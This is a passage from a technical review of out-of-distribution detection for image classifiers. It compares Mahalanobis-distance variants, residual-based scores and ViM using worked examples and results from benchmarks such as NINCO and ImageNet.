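Estimates from a finite training set are also worst in the low-variance directions. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this effect with simulated data that satisfied the Gaussian assumption. They drew $n$ training vectors and $n$ test vectors from the same Gaussian, which had $d$ independent features of variance 1, then fitted a mean and covariance to the training vectors.

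The training vectors always have an average squared distance of exactly $d$ from the fitted mean. For fresh vectors from the same Gaussian, the average is

$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2}\approx\frac{d}{1-d/n}.$$

With 2,000 features and 5,000 training vectors, about what a large ResNet has for one class of CIFAR-10, the typical squared distance is 3,336 for fresh vectors and 2,000 for training vectors. The corresponding distances are 57.8 and 44.7, so a limit set from the training distances would reject practically every familiar input. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that novel inputs are recognisable only at distances above about 62. With 20,000 training vectors, this threshold drops to 50.

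They also shifted the mean of the test Gaussian by 8 to simulate near-novel inputs, and reported that with 5,000 training vectors the distance couldn't distinguish these from fresh familiar ones. Their statistics suggest that it could, though imperfectly. The t-statistic for the difference was 39 with 5,000 vectors and 154 with 50,000, but much of the increase came from test sets that were also ten times larger. Converted to AUROC, the two results are about 71% and 75%, and a perfectly known covariance would give only 76%. Here the sampling error makes a limit based on the training distances unusable but only modestly worsens the ranking of inputs by distance.

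The ranking fails when the number of training vectors approaches the number of features. In a second simulation, with two classes of 1,000 training vectors each and 2,000 features, the AUROC was about 50%. Subtracting the two class means leaves at most 1,998 independent directions, so the shared covariance matrix has no inverse. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, had an AUROC above 80% on the same data.

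Maciejewski and colleagues then compared four distances on two real networks, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 features and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with 1,664 features. The table gives the AUROC. "Variances only" ignores the covariances between features.

| Familiar and novel images | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
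| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |

The shared covariance did worst on both near-novel pairs. Sampling error can't be the main reason, because with 50,000 training images and 2,048 features it should inflate the squared distance of fresh images by only about 4%. Linderman and colleagues found the same weakness with a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. On near-novel images, the distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 58.9%, compared with 80.3% for confidence in the top class.

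### Shrinking the covariance

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a weighted average of itself and a more stable matrix, often a spherical one:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\tau I .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\tau$ is the mean eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue $\hat\lambda$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\hat\lambda+\alpha\tau$, which moves it toward $\tau$. The resulting matrix is invertible for any $\alpha$ above zero, even with fewer images than features. At $\alpha=1$ the score is the Euclidean distance, up to scale.

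Maciejewski and colleagues did not test shrinkage, but random matrix theory predicts its effect in their simulation. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but the estimates from 5,000 vectors range from about 0.14 to 2.7. The squared distance divides by these estimates, so where they are near 0.14, ordinary squared deviations look seven times too large. Shrinkage with $\alpha=0.5$ narrows the range of eigenvalues to between 0.57 and 1.8. The average squared distance then falls to about 2,200 for fresh vectors and 1,800 for training vectors, which reduces the gap between them from 67% to 22%.

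The method does unusually well in that example because the true covariance is spherical. For the plate, with variances of 9, 4 and 0.01, the mean eigenvalue is 4.34. Even $\alpha=0.01$ raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.053. The squared distance of point B, half a unit above the plate, then drops from 25 to 4.7, so the test misses it.

Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, and *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies it to text classifiers with as few as five examples per class. But a matrix with a small average error can still have inaccurate values for its smallest eigenvalues, which affect the distance most. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* (2025) instead adjusts the eigenvalues non-linearly. Its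 method is designed for very unequal eigenvalues and keeps the false-alarm rate of the $T^2$ test near its nominal value when the numbers of features and samples are both large.

One can also shrink each class's covariance towards the shared one. Linderman and colleagues did this with a score that compares each class with a background distribution. On near-novel images, AUROC rose from 89.8% to 90.6% for CIFAR-10 but fell from 79.3% to 70.7% for ImageNet. They attribute the drop to overfitting, since separate matrices for 1,000 classes have far too many entries to estimate.

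*ReMaD* (2026) keeps only the leading directions that hold 95% of the variance, on the grounds that the rest are noise that the distance would magnify. This in-subspace distance uses class means and would lose part of the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found in the low-variance directions. Sjögren and Trygg also note that a distance within the first $k$ directions avoids having to invert a singular covariance matrix. But their main test is the length of the residual, which uses the discarded directions without estimating a variance for any of them.

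## Pretrained image models that fit or break the Gaussian assumption

Most people who use an image classifier don't train it from scratch but download a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on millions of images. They use its features as they are or fine-tune it by training it further on their own classes. Whether one Gaussian per class describes the features depends on how the backbone was trained. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured how much this matters by running the same detector on 22 public backbones.

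### The same detector on 22 backbones

Janiak and colleagues used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as the familiar data for every backbone, including those pretrained on many other images. They fitted the detector to the training images and measured FPR95 with the validation images as the familiar inputs. The novel images came from five collections. NINCO and SSB-Hard are near-novel, with objects similar to those in ImageNet. iNaturalist (wild species), Textures and OpenImages-O (mixed photographs) are far-novel.

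Averaged over the five collections, FPR95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%. The best backbone was ViT-L, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k (a bigger collection with about 21,000 classes) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The worst was a version of the transformer EVA02 trained on the ImageNet-21k classes but not on ImageNet's 1,000. Architecture alone doesn't explain the range, since the smaller ViT-B had an FPR95 of 35.7% when trained on both collections in turn, 45.7% on ImageNet only and 53.2% on ImageNet-21k only.

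Near-novel images were much harder to detect. Even the best backbone missed 58.3% of them on SSB-Hard, whereas DINOv2, which was trained without labels, missed only 1.4% of the iNaturalist images.

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to which backbones will work. Müller and Hein compared a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet to a ViT-B with 84.5%. The SwinV2 accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images, while the ViT-B accepted 31.3%.

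### Which directions carry the signal

To find out where the detector gets its information, Janiak and colleagues split the distance into its terms along the eigenvectors of the shared covariance. If $y_i$ is an input's deviation from its nearest class mean along direction $i$, the separation in that direction is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{novel}}[y_i^2]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[y_i^2]}{\lambda_i}.$$

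They also recomputed FPR95 with only the first $K$ directions, then with only the last $K$. Some backbones came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. For the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet-21k, the best result came mainly from the low-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi had also found the signal there in a much smaller network.

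A large separation did not guarantee a low FPR95. One version of the BEiTv2 transformer had larger values of $S_i$ than another in many directions but detected novel images no better. A few extreme inputs can make an average large. If a tenth of novel inputs have a scaled squared deviation of 100 in some direction and the rest have 1, the mean is 10.9, compared with 1 for familiar inputs, but 90% of the novel inputs look ordinary in that direction.

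In other models, the low-variance directions make detection worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, projected the features of small convolutional networks onto the leading principal directions before computing the Mahalanobis distance. This improved detection in 50 of 64 comparisons. The directions to keep therefore have to be chosen separately for each backbone.

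### Near-novel inputs and the relative distance

In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, nine feature directions separate the classes, and variation in the other 503 could hide a near-novel image's deviation in those nine. If the features are Gaussian, the 503 directions add 503 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so an extra 20 from the nine would be too small to stand out.

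Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, remove the common part by subtraction. They fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features without regard to class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$R(z)=\min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right]-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

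The difference is a likelihood ratio, with the overall Gaussian used in place of the unknown density of novel inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* contrasts this relative distance, which has nothing to tune, with an earlier variant that keeps only some of the eigenvectors and requires choosing how many.

In this example, two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and both features have a variance of 1 within each class. Over all the data, the first feature has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and the second has a variance of 1. The table compares three points.

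| Point | Distance to nearest class | Distance to overall mean | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 7.15 | −0.9 |
| Near-novel, (1, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| Far-novel, (3, 6) | 36 | 36.9 | −0.9 |

The plain distance ranks the familiar point as more novel than the near-novel one because the familiar point deviates in the feature that the classes share. The relative distance ranks these two correctly, but it gives the third point, which is six standard deviations out in the shared feature, the same score as the familiar one.

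More generally, suppose a direction has variance $w$ within classes and variance $b$ between the class means. Apart from terms that depend on where the class mean lies, subtraction leaves a fraction $b/(w+b)$ of that direction's contribution. This is 90% for the first feature in the example and zero for the second. The method therefore discards directions in which the class means don't differ, and these often reveal far-novel inputs.

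Ren, Fort and colleagues reported that the relative distance raised AUROC by up to 15 percentage points, with the largest gain on a genomics benchmark. Janiak and colleagues found that it lowered the average FPR95 on 15 of their 22 backbones. It helped most on backbones that had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet. For the EVA02 version on which the plain distance performed worst, FPR95 fell from 56.5% to 36.7%. One plausible reason is that a network trained to tell 21,000 classes apart has many features that vary within each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

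Their detailed results give less support to the idea that the method suits near-novel inputs in general. It improved detection for 17 of the 22 backbones on NINCO but worsened it for 17 on SSB-Hard, the other near-novel collection, though by less than a percentage point for six of those. It also raised the FPR95 of DINOv2 from 33.8% to 41.4%, and detection got worse on all five collections.

### Feature lengths and Mahalanobis++

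The relative distance still relies on Gaussians, but in many backbones the lengths of the feature vectors alone rule out a Gaussian fit. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class have nearly the same length, because the squared length stays close to the total variance plus $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. With 1,024 independent features of mean zero and variance 1, the length averages 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Müller and Hein found that feature lengths in SwinV2 vary far more than this, both within and between classes.

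They also measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance. In a typical direction, the difference was about 51% for SwinV2 and 22% for the ViT-B that did so well on NINCO. That ViT-B was trained with augreg, a carefully chosen mix of image alterations and regularization, and its feature lengths were roughly those expected under a Gaussian.

Varying feature vector lengths matter because the shared covariance has to accommodate the long vectors, which makes it too loose for the short ones. In SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or novel. The detector caught more novel images when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the images' feature vectors, and fewer when they shortened them. This effect also explains why the detector can accept plain black or single-colour images as familiar, since these often produce short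 feature vectors.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length 1 before anything else happens:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The class means and the shared covariance are then those of the scaled training vectors.

In an example with two features, the training vectors of one class point in the directions (0.96, ±0.28) and those of the other in the directions (±0.28, 0.96). Each direction has one vector of length 2 and one of length 10. The class means are (5.76, 0) and (0, 5.76), and the shared variance is 9.41 for each feature, with zero covariance between them. The novel vectors point exactly halfway between the classes.

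| Vector | Squared distance before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, length 2 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| Familiar, length 10 | 2.40 | 2.0 |
| Novel, length 2 | 2.22 | 14.4 |
| Novel, length 10 | 5.50 | 14.4 |

Before scaling, any limit that accepts the long familiar vectors also accepts the short novel one. After scaling, a wide gap separates the familiar vectors' scores from the novel one's. The drawback is that a vector of length 100 in the direction (0.96, 0.28) now also scores 2.0, although no familiar vector is nearly that long.

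Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet models with the same five novel collections. The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three models got worse. Two of these were ViTs trained with augreg, whose feature lengths needed no correction, and the third was a ResNet-50. They also tested three models on 17 types of simple synthetic images. The plain distance accepted at least 10% of the images for 5, 10 and 14 of the types, depending on the model, while Mahalanobis++ never accepted that many for any type.

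Scaling made the class variances of SwinV2 more alike but not equal. Their typical difference from the shared variance fell from 51% to 35%. The familiar images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. If images from every class were equally likely to be rejected, the 2,500 rejected images would come from about 920 classes.

### Predicting failure from familiar images alone

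Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to predict, without using novel images, whether Mahalanobis distance will work on a pretrained backbone. They settled on the product of two quantities.

One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, roughly the number of directions in which the familiar data extend around a typical point. If the data locally fill $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows as $r^m$. The distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from a feature vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours then give an estimate:

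$$m(z)=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged over inputs. If the logarithms average −0.05, for instance, $m$ is 20.

The other quantity is the slope $s$ of a line fitted to $\ln\lambda_i$ against $i$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the shared covariance. With a slope of −0.005, each eigenvalue is about 0.5% smaller than the one before, and the variance falls by a factor of 46 over 768 directions. The product $m|s|$ is then 0.1, typical of the values they plot.

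Across backbones, a lower product went with a lower FPR95. In the slides of their conference talk, Janiak and colleagues put the strength of the correlation at about 0.85. (They print it with a minus sign, presumably because the slope itself is negative.)

This correlation is strong, but it may not be causal. The backbones come from a few families that share architectures and training data, so they amount to fewer than 22 independent cases. The researchers settled on the product after correlating more than a dozen geometric measures with detection results, apparently on the same backbones. Their explanation also fits the finding poorly. They argue that data with few local dimensions need compact classes, which they associate with a steep slope. But a low product means few local dimensions and a shallow slope, which by that argument should be a bad combination.

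They did run some interventions, on a formula that splits the squared distance exactly into two factors. For a deviation $\delta$ from the class mean,

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ that lies along direction $i$. Rotating the deviations at random changed how much the second factor varied between familiar inputs, and giving every input the same shares removed that variation entirely. These experiments show what makes familiar scores spread out. They don't show that changing $m|s|$ changes how many novel inputs pass.

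### Scaling lengths by a chosen exponent

Janiak and colleagues also use the product to adjust the features. Their radial scaling generalises Mahalanobis++ with an exponent β:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

The direction stays the same and the length becomes $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 gives unit length. In the example with lengths of 2 and 10, β = 0.5 changes them to 1.41 and 3.16. The short novel vector then scores 4.1 and the long familiar ones 2.5, a much smaller difference than at β = 1. A negative β exaggerates the differences in length, and at β = 2 the longest vectors become the shortest.

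The best value of β varied widely with the backbone and the novel collection. To choose β without novel images, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ for values from −2 to 2 and take the interior value whose product is furthest from the average of the products at the two ends. On most backbones, this is where the product is highest. Across backbones, however, a low product went with better detection, so the rule usually moves the product in what should be the wrong direction. The researchers correctly note that a pattern across models need not hold within one model, but this leaves the rule with mainly empirical support.

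The table gives the average FPR95 over the five novel collections for some of their backbones and for all 21 on which they compared every version.

| Backbone and training | Plain | Relative | Unit length | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 25.3% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| DINOv2, no labels | 33.8% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| ViT-B, CLIP, then ImageNet-12k and ImageNet | 33.5% | 32.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
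| BEiTv2, ImageNet-21k classes | 43.6% | 33.1% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| EVA02, ImageNet-21k classes | 56.5% | 36.7% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| EVA02-L, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 37.0% | 32.6% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Average of 21 | 40.4% | 38.3% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

(CLIP trains a network to match images with captions.) Scaling features to unit length fixes the problem for BEiTv2 but does little for EVA02, which needs the relative Mahalanobis distance, and the best ViT needs neither change.

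The chosen β did better than both fixed values on 10 of the 21 backbones, matched the better one on four and did worse than at least one of them on seven. On EVA02-L it did worse than both. On average it outperformed unit length by 0.4 percentage points, or by 0.7 on the 12 backbones in the paper's main table. For those 12, Janiak and colleagues report that FPR95 on the near-novel collections fell from 59.0% to 57.8%. More than half of the near-novel images still pass as familiar, and rescaling cannot help detect any whose features don't reflect the novelty.

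### The spread of the distances to all classes

All these scores use the distance to the nearest class and ignore how far the input lies from the others. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that a familiar image is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from all the rest. For a novel image, the nearest class stands out less, so the distances to the different classes vary less. They subtract a multiple of this variance from the Mahalanobis++ score:

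$$N(z)=\min_c M_c^2(\hat z)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[M_c^2(\hat z)\right].$$

Their explanation relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the means spread out until every pair is equally far apart. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. If its corners are at distance 1 from the centre, a familiar input at one corner has squared Euclidean distances of 0, 3 and 3 to the three means, and the variance of these values is 2.

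Now take a novel vector of length 1 that lies partly outside the plane of the triangle. It points towards one corner with an in-plane component of 0.6 and rises 0.8 above the plane. Its squared distances are 0.8, 2.6 and 2.6, with a variance of 0.72. Its squared residual from the plane is 0.64, and 2 × (1 − 0.64) is also 0.72. The agreement is no accident. For $C$ such classes with means at distance 1 from the centre, and for any centred feature vector of length 1,

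$$\mathrm{Var}_c=\frac{4\,(1-Q)}{C-1},$$

where $Q$ is the squared residual from the subspace spanned by the class means. In this idealised case, then, MahaVar combines a distance with a residual test.

The link is less exact in practice, because the detector uses Mahalanobis distances and does not centre the features. Kim and Yoon did check its main premise, and found that familiar inputs on average had more of their squared length inside the subspace than novel ones in all 22 combinations of backbone and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

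On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the variance term lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7% and raised AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. Results also improved on both near-novel collections, but FPR95 rose slightly on Textures. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 70.3% to 68.0%. The variance is nearly useless on its own, with an AUROC of 59.9%.

A thousand equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions. The AUROC gain was about 1.2 percentage points on both a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and a Swin transformer with 1,024 features, and 0.3 points on a ViT with 768. Kim and Yoon suggest using the variance term when there are at least about as many features as classes. This rule of thumb is based on three networks. They also chose α using novel validation images, which radial scaling doesn't require.

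### Where the rankings disagree

Scaling feature vectors to unit length usually helps, but the size of the improvement varies between studies. Müller and Hein report an average reduction in FPR95 of 7.6 percentage points, Janiak and colleagues 2.8, and Kim and Yoon about 15 on their three networks. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of models. Janiak and colleagues tested only standard vision transformers, while several of the largest improvements in Müller and Hein's study came from other designs, including Swin transformers and convolutional networks. For one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

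They also disagree about whether subtracting the overall Gaussian helps once the vectors have unit length. Müller and Hein found the plain distance clearly better, with an FPR95 of 34.9% against 38.9% for the relative distance. Janiak and colleagues found the two level, at 37.6% and 37.5%, and the relative distance better on NINCO, at 42.1% against 45.0%. ResNets account for part of the difference. On a ResNet-101, the scaled relative distance had an FPR95 of 66.8% and the scaled plain distance 43.5%. The absolute figures are not comparable either, since for what appears to be the same ViT-B, Müller and Hein report a classification accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 25.7%, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% and 35.7%.

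How the distances compare with other kinds of detector also depends on which models are tested. Müller and Hein find that Mahalanobis++ scores 7 points higher than ViM, which uses the residual, while Janiak and colleagues find almost no difference between them. Kim and Yoon report the best average on ImageNet for MahaVar, but on the ResNet-50 it does worse than methods that rescale the network's activations. One of those methods, SCALE, drops to an AUROC of 63.6% on the Swin transformer. Kim and Yoon don't include the relative distance or radial scaling, so their results don't show how MahaVar ranks against either.

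Results disagree most on smaller datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained a small convolutional network, VGG-13, in three ways and fine-tuned a ViT, then used rank tests to find which scores were statistically tied for best in each setting. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but it rarely reached the top group. That group consisted mostly of scores based on logits, class means or decision boundaries on VGG-13, and mostly of reconstruction and residual scores on the ViT. Müller and Hein, by contrast, found Mahalanobis++ the best method on average for CIFAR-100, at 44.1% against 50.9% for the runner-up (lower is better). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results on 47 ImageNet models are closer to Müller and Hein's. Mahalanobis++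 was the single best score in 34% of those cases, more often than any other, and the plain distance was best in 6%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use the geometry of the familiar features to predict which detectors would do well. They trained a predictor on eight measures of neural collapse from the VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks trained on the same data. Its shortlist of detectors reduced the average loss relative to the ideal choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best fixed detector. On the ImageNet models and the fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

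## ViM and later scores built on the residual

In the idealised case behind MahaVar, the spread of an input's distances to the class means depends on its residual from the subspace those means span. Several other detectors measure a residual directly and do not use the distance to the nearest class.

### Why familiar features should fill few directions

The argument for a residual test relies on neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, each class's features gather at the class mean. If the collapse were complete, a network with ten classes would map every familiar input to one of ten points, and nine directions would be enough to reconstruct those points exactly, however many features the network had.

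Trained networks collapse only partially. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, examined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At the last layer they tested, 29 of the 512 directions held 99.5% of the variance, whereas full collapse would leave nine directions. At two earlier layers, the same share of the variance was spread over 239 of 256 directions and 463 of 512.

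Novel inputs may leave the subspace because training never constrains their features. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a more specific reason. In a ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, at least 1,048 directions have no effect on any logit and therefore don't affect the training loss. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training aligns all features, including those of novel inputs, with the known classes, but leaves the unused directions largely unchanged, so differences between images remain there.

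This argument fits poorly with neural collapse, though. If a direction does not affect the loss, the loss does not shrink familiar features along it either, so how much they vary there has to be measured in each network.

### Feature reconstruction error

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, used the length of the residual, $\sqrt{Q}$, as a novelty score and called it the feature reconstruction error (FRE). In the 2022 experiments they fitted a separate subspace to each class, once with PCA and once with kernel PCA, the non-linear form of PCA used in the factory charts. The table shows the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the novel images. Using confidence in the top class as the score gave 93.4%.

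| Layer | Directions holding 99.5% of variance | Mahalanobis distance | FRE, PCA | FRE, kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last tested | 29 of 512 | 95.2% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Middle | 239 of 256 | 86.4% | 48.5% | 92.4% |
| Earliest | 463 of 512 | 94.6% | 77.2% | 98.5% |

The PCA residual did best where the features fill few directions. At the middle layer, where they nearly fill the space, it did no better than chance. (The direction counts pool all ten classes, so the subspace of a single class may be smaller.) Kernel PCA could still detect novel inputs at both earlier layers, which suggests that familiar features there lie on a curved surface that a flat subspace can't fit.

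FRE takes little compute and needs little data. Training on a fifth of the images lowered the AUROC by less than a percentage point in most cases. Ndiour and colleagues also applied it to defect detection, fitting PCA to the features of a pretrained EfficientNet on defect-free images only. On magnetic tiles, the AUROC was 99.2%, compared with 97.9% for the best competing method. On MVTec, a set of photos of manufactured goods, it was 98.4%, slightly below the 99.1% of PatchCore, a method that stores a large bank of features.

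### ViM, step by step

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines the residual with the logits. Its method, virtual-logit matching, turns the residual into the logit of an extra class for novel inputs and then computes the softmax as usual.

The first step moves the origin of the feature space so that the biases disappear from the logits. If $W$ holds one weight vector per class and $b$ the biases, then

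$$l = W^\top z+b = W^\top(z-o),\qquad o=-(W^\top)^{+}b,$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse. A single logit of $2z+6$, for instance, equals $2(z+3)$, so its new origin is $-3$. With more classes than features, no shift removes all the biases in general, and the pseudoinverse gives the closest fit. This affects only the residual, because ViM keeps the network's own logits.

In the second step, ViM finds the principal directions of the training features, measured from $o$ rather than from their mean. It keeps the first $k$ directions and computes the length of the residual, $\lVert r\rVert$.

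A residual length has no natural scale next to a logit, so the third step multiplies it by a constant:

$$l_0=\alpha\lVert r\rVert,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sum_i \max_c l_c(z_i)}{\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert}.$$

The sums run over a sample of training images. On average, the virtual logit $l_0$ then equals the largest real logit. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(z)=\frac{e^{l_0}}{e^{l_0}+\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{l_c}}.$$

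Take a classifier with three classes whose training images have an average largest logit of 10 and an average residual length of 2, so $\alpha=5$. A familiar image with logits 10, 2 and 1 and a residual length of 1.8 has a virtual logit of 9. Its score is

$$\frac{e^9}{e^9+e^{10}+e^2+e^1}=\frac{8{,}103}{30{,}140}=26.9\%.$$

The table compares it with three novel images.

| Input | Logits | Residual length | Virtual logit | ViM score |
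|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10, 2, 1 | 1.8 | 9 | 26.9% |
| Novel, longer residual | 10, 2, 1 | 2.6 | 13 | 95.3% |
| Novel, low logits | 4, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 9 | 98.8% |
| Novel, longer residual and higher logit | 14, 2, 1 | 2.6 | 13 | 26.9% |

The last image gets the same score as the familiar one because its confident logit cancels its long residual. Wang and colleagues show why: ViM ranks inputs exactly as the difference

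$$\alpha\lVert r\rVert-\ln\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{l_c}$$

does. The second term, the log of the summed exponentials, is known as the energy score and is usually close to the largest logit. A pair of separate control charts would still flag the last image for its residual.

### What the logits miss

ViM combines the residual with the logits instead of a distance inside the principal subspace. This choice matters far from the training data, because the distance grows as the features move away from the centre in any direction, whereas a class's logit keeps rising as they move further along that class's weight vector.

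Suppose another input lies in the same direction from $o$ as the familiar image but twice as far away. Its logits are 20, 4 and 2, its virtual logit is 18, and its ViM score is 11.9%. ViM therefore ranks it as more familiar than the original image. An in-subspace distance would flag it if familiar features never lie that far from $o$.

ViM can also miss novel inputs with very short feature vectors. At the shifted origin, the residual and all the logits are zero, so the score is $1/(C+1)$. This is 25% for three classes, again below the score of the familiar image, and 0.1% for 1,000 classes. By comparison, a training image whose virtual logit matches its largest real logit scores about 50%.

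### The original ImageNet results

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on ImageNet classifiers with four sets of novel images, including OpenImage-O, which they built for these tests. The table shows the AUROC for BiT, a large ResNet variant trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 78.5% |
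| Residual | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.9% |

ViM beat both of its components on every collection. Its average FPR95 was 41.5%, compared with 53.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. It also had the highest average AUROC on the five other networks tested, although on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k it only narrowly beat the Mahalanobis distance, 96.2% to 96.0%.

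On iNaturalist, two scores that don't use the residual did better than ViM with the BiT model. Wang and colleagues note that these images had the shortest residuals of the four collections, averaging 4.65, compared with 8.16 for Textures. They expect ViM to gain little when residuals are short.

The scale $\alpha$ seems well chosen, since the original value was the best overall in tests that multiplied it by various factors. A larger factor would help with some novel images and hurt with others, and there was no apparent way to know in advance which.

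### The NINCO re-evaluation

Two of the four collections are flawed because many of their images contain objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the usual test collections and found such objects in 20.2% of ImageNet-O and 20.0% of Textures, even after Wang and colleagues had removed four overlapping categories from Textures. The rates were much lower in OpenImage-O (4.9%) and iNaturalist (2.5%). The rate was 41.6% in SSB-Hard, where even the best backbone in Janiak and colleagues' study missed most of the images.

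ViM achieved its best result on BiT, where it accepted only 4.7% of the Textures images as familiar. It must therefore have rejected at least three quarters of those that do contain a familiar object, and the benchmark counted these rejections as successes. ImageNet-O also puts confidence scores at a disadvantage, because its makers selected images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident.

To replace such collections, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They compared eleven detection methods on a wide range of ImageNet classifiers. The best combination was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the plain Mahalanobis distance. ViM also clearly beat the confidence baseline on that network, and a pretrained BiT with ViM outperformed every network trained only on ImageNet. On most other networks,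 the relative Mahalanobis distance was the best method or close to it. Even the best combination wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals (ImageNet has sea lions) and 84% of donuts (ImageNet has bagels).

Some of the worst failures were on single-colour images, which are much like the input from a camera with a covered lens. On the same ViT, ViM accepted every plain white image and 46% of the plain grey ones, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted none. On a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, both methods accepted every black, white and grey image. Short feature vectors are a likely cause. Müller and Hein found that single-colour images often produce them, and ViM gives low scores to feature vectors near the shifted origin.

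### Where ViM stands now

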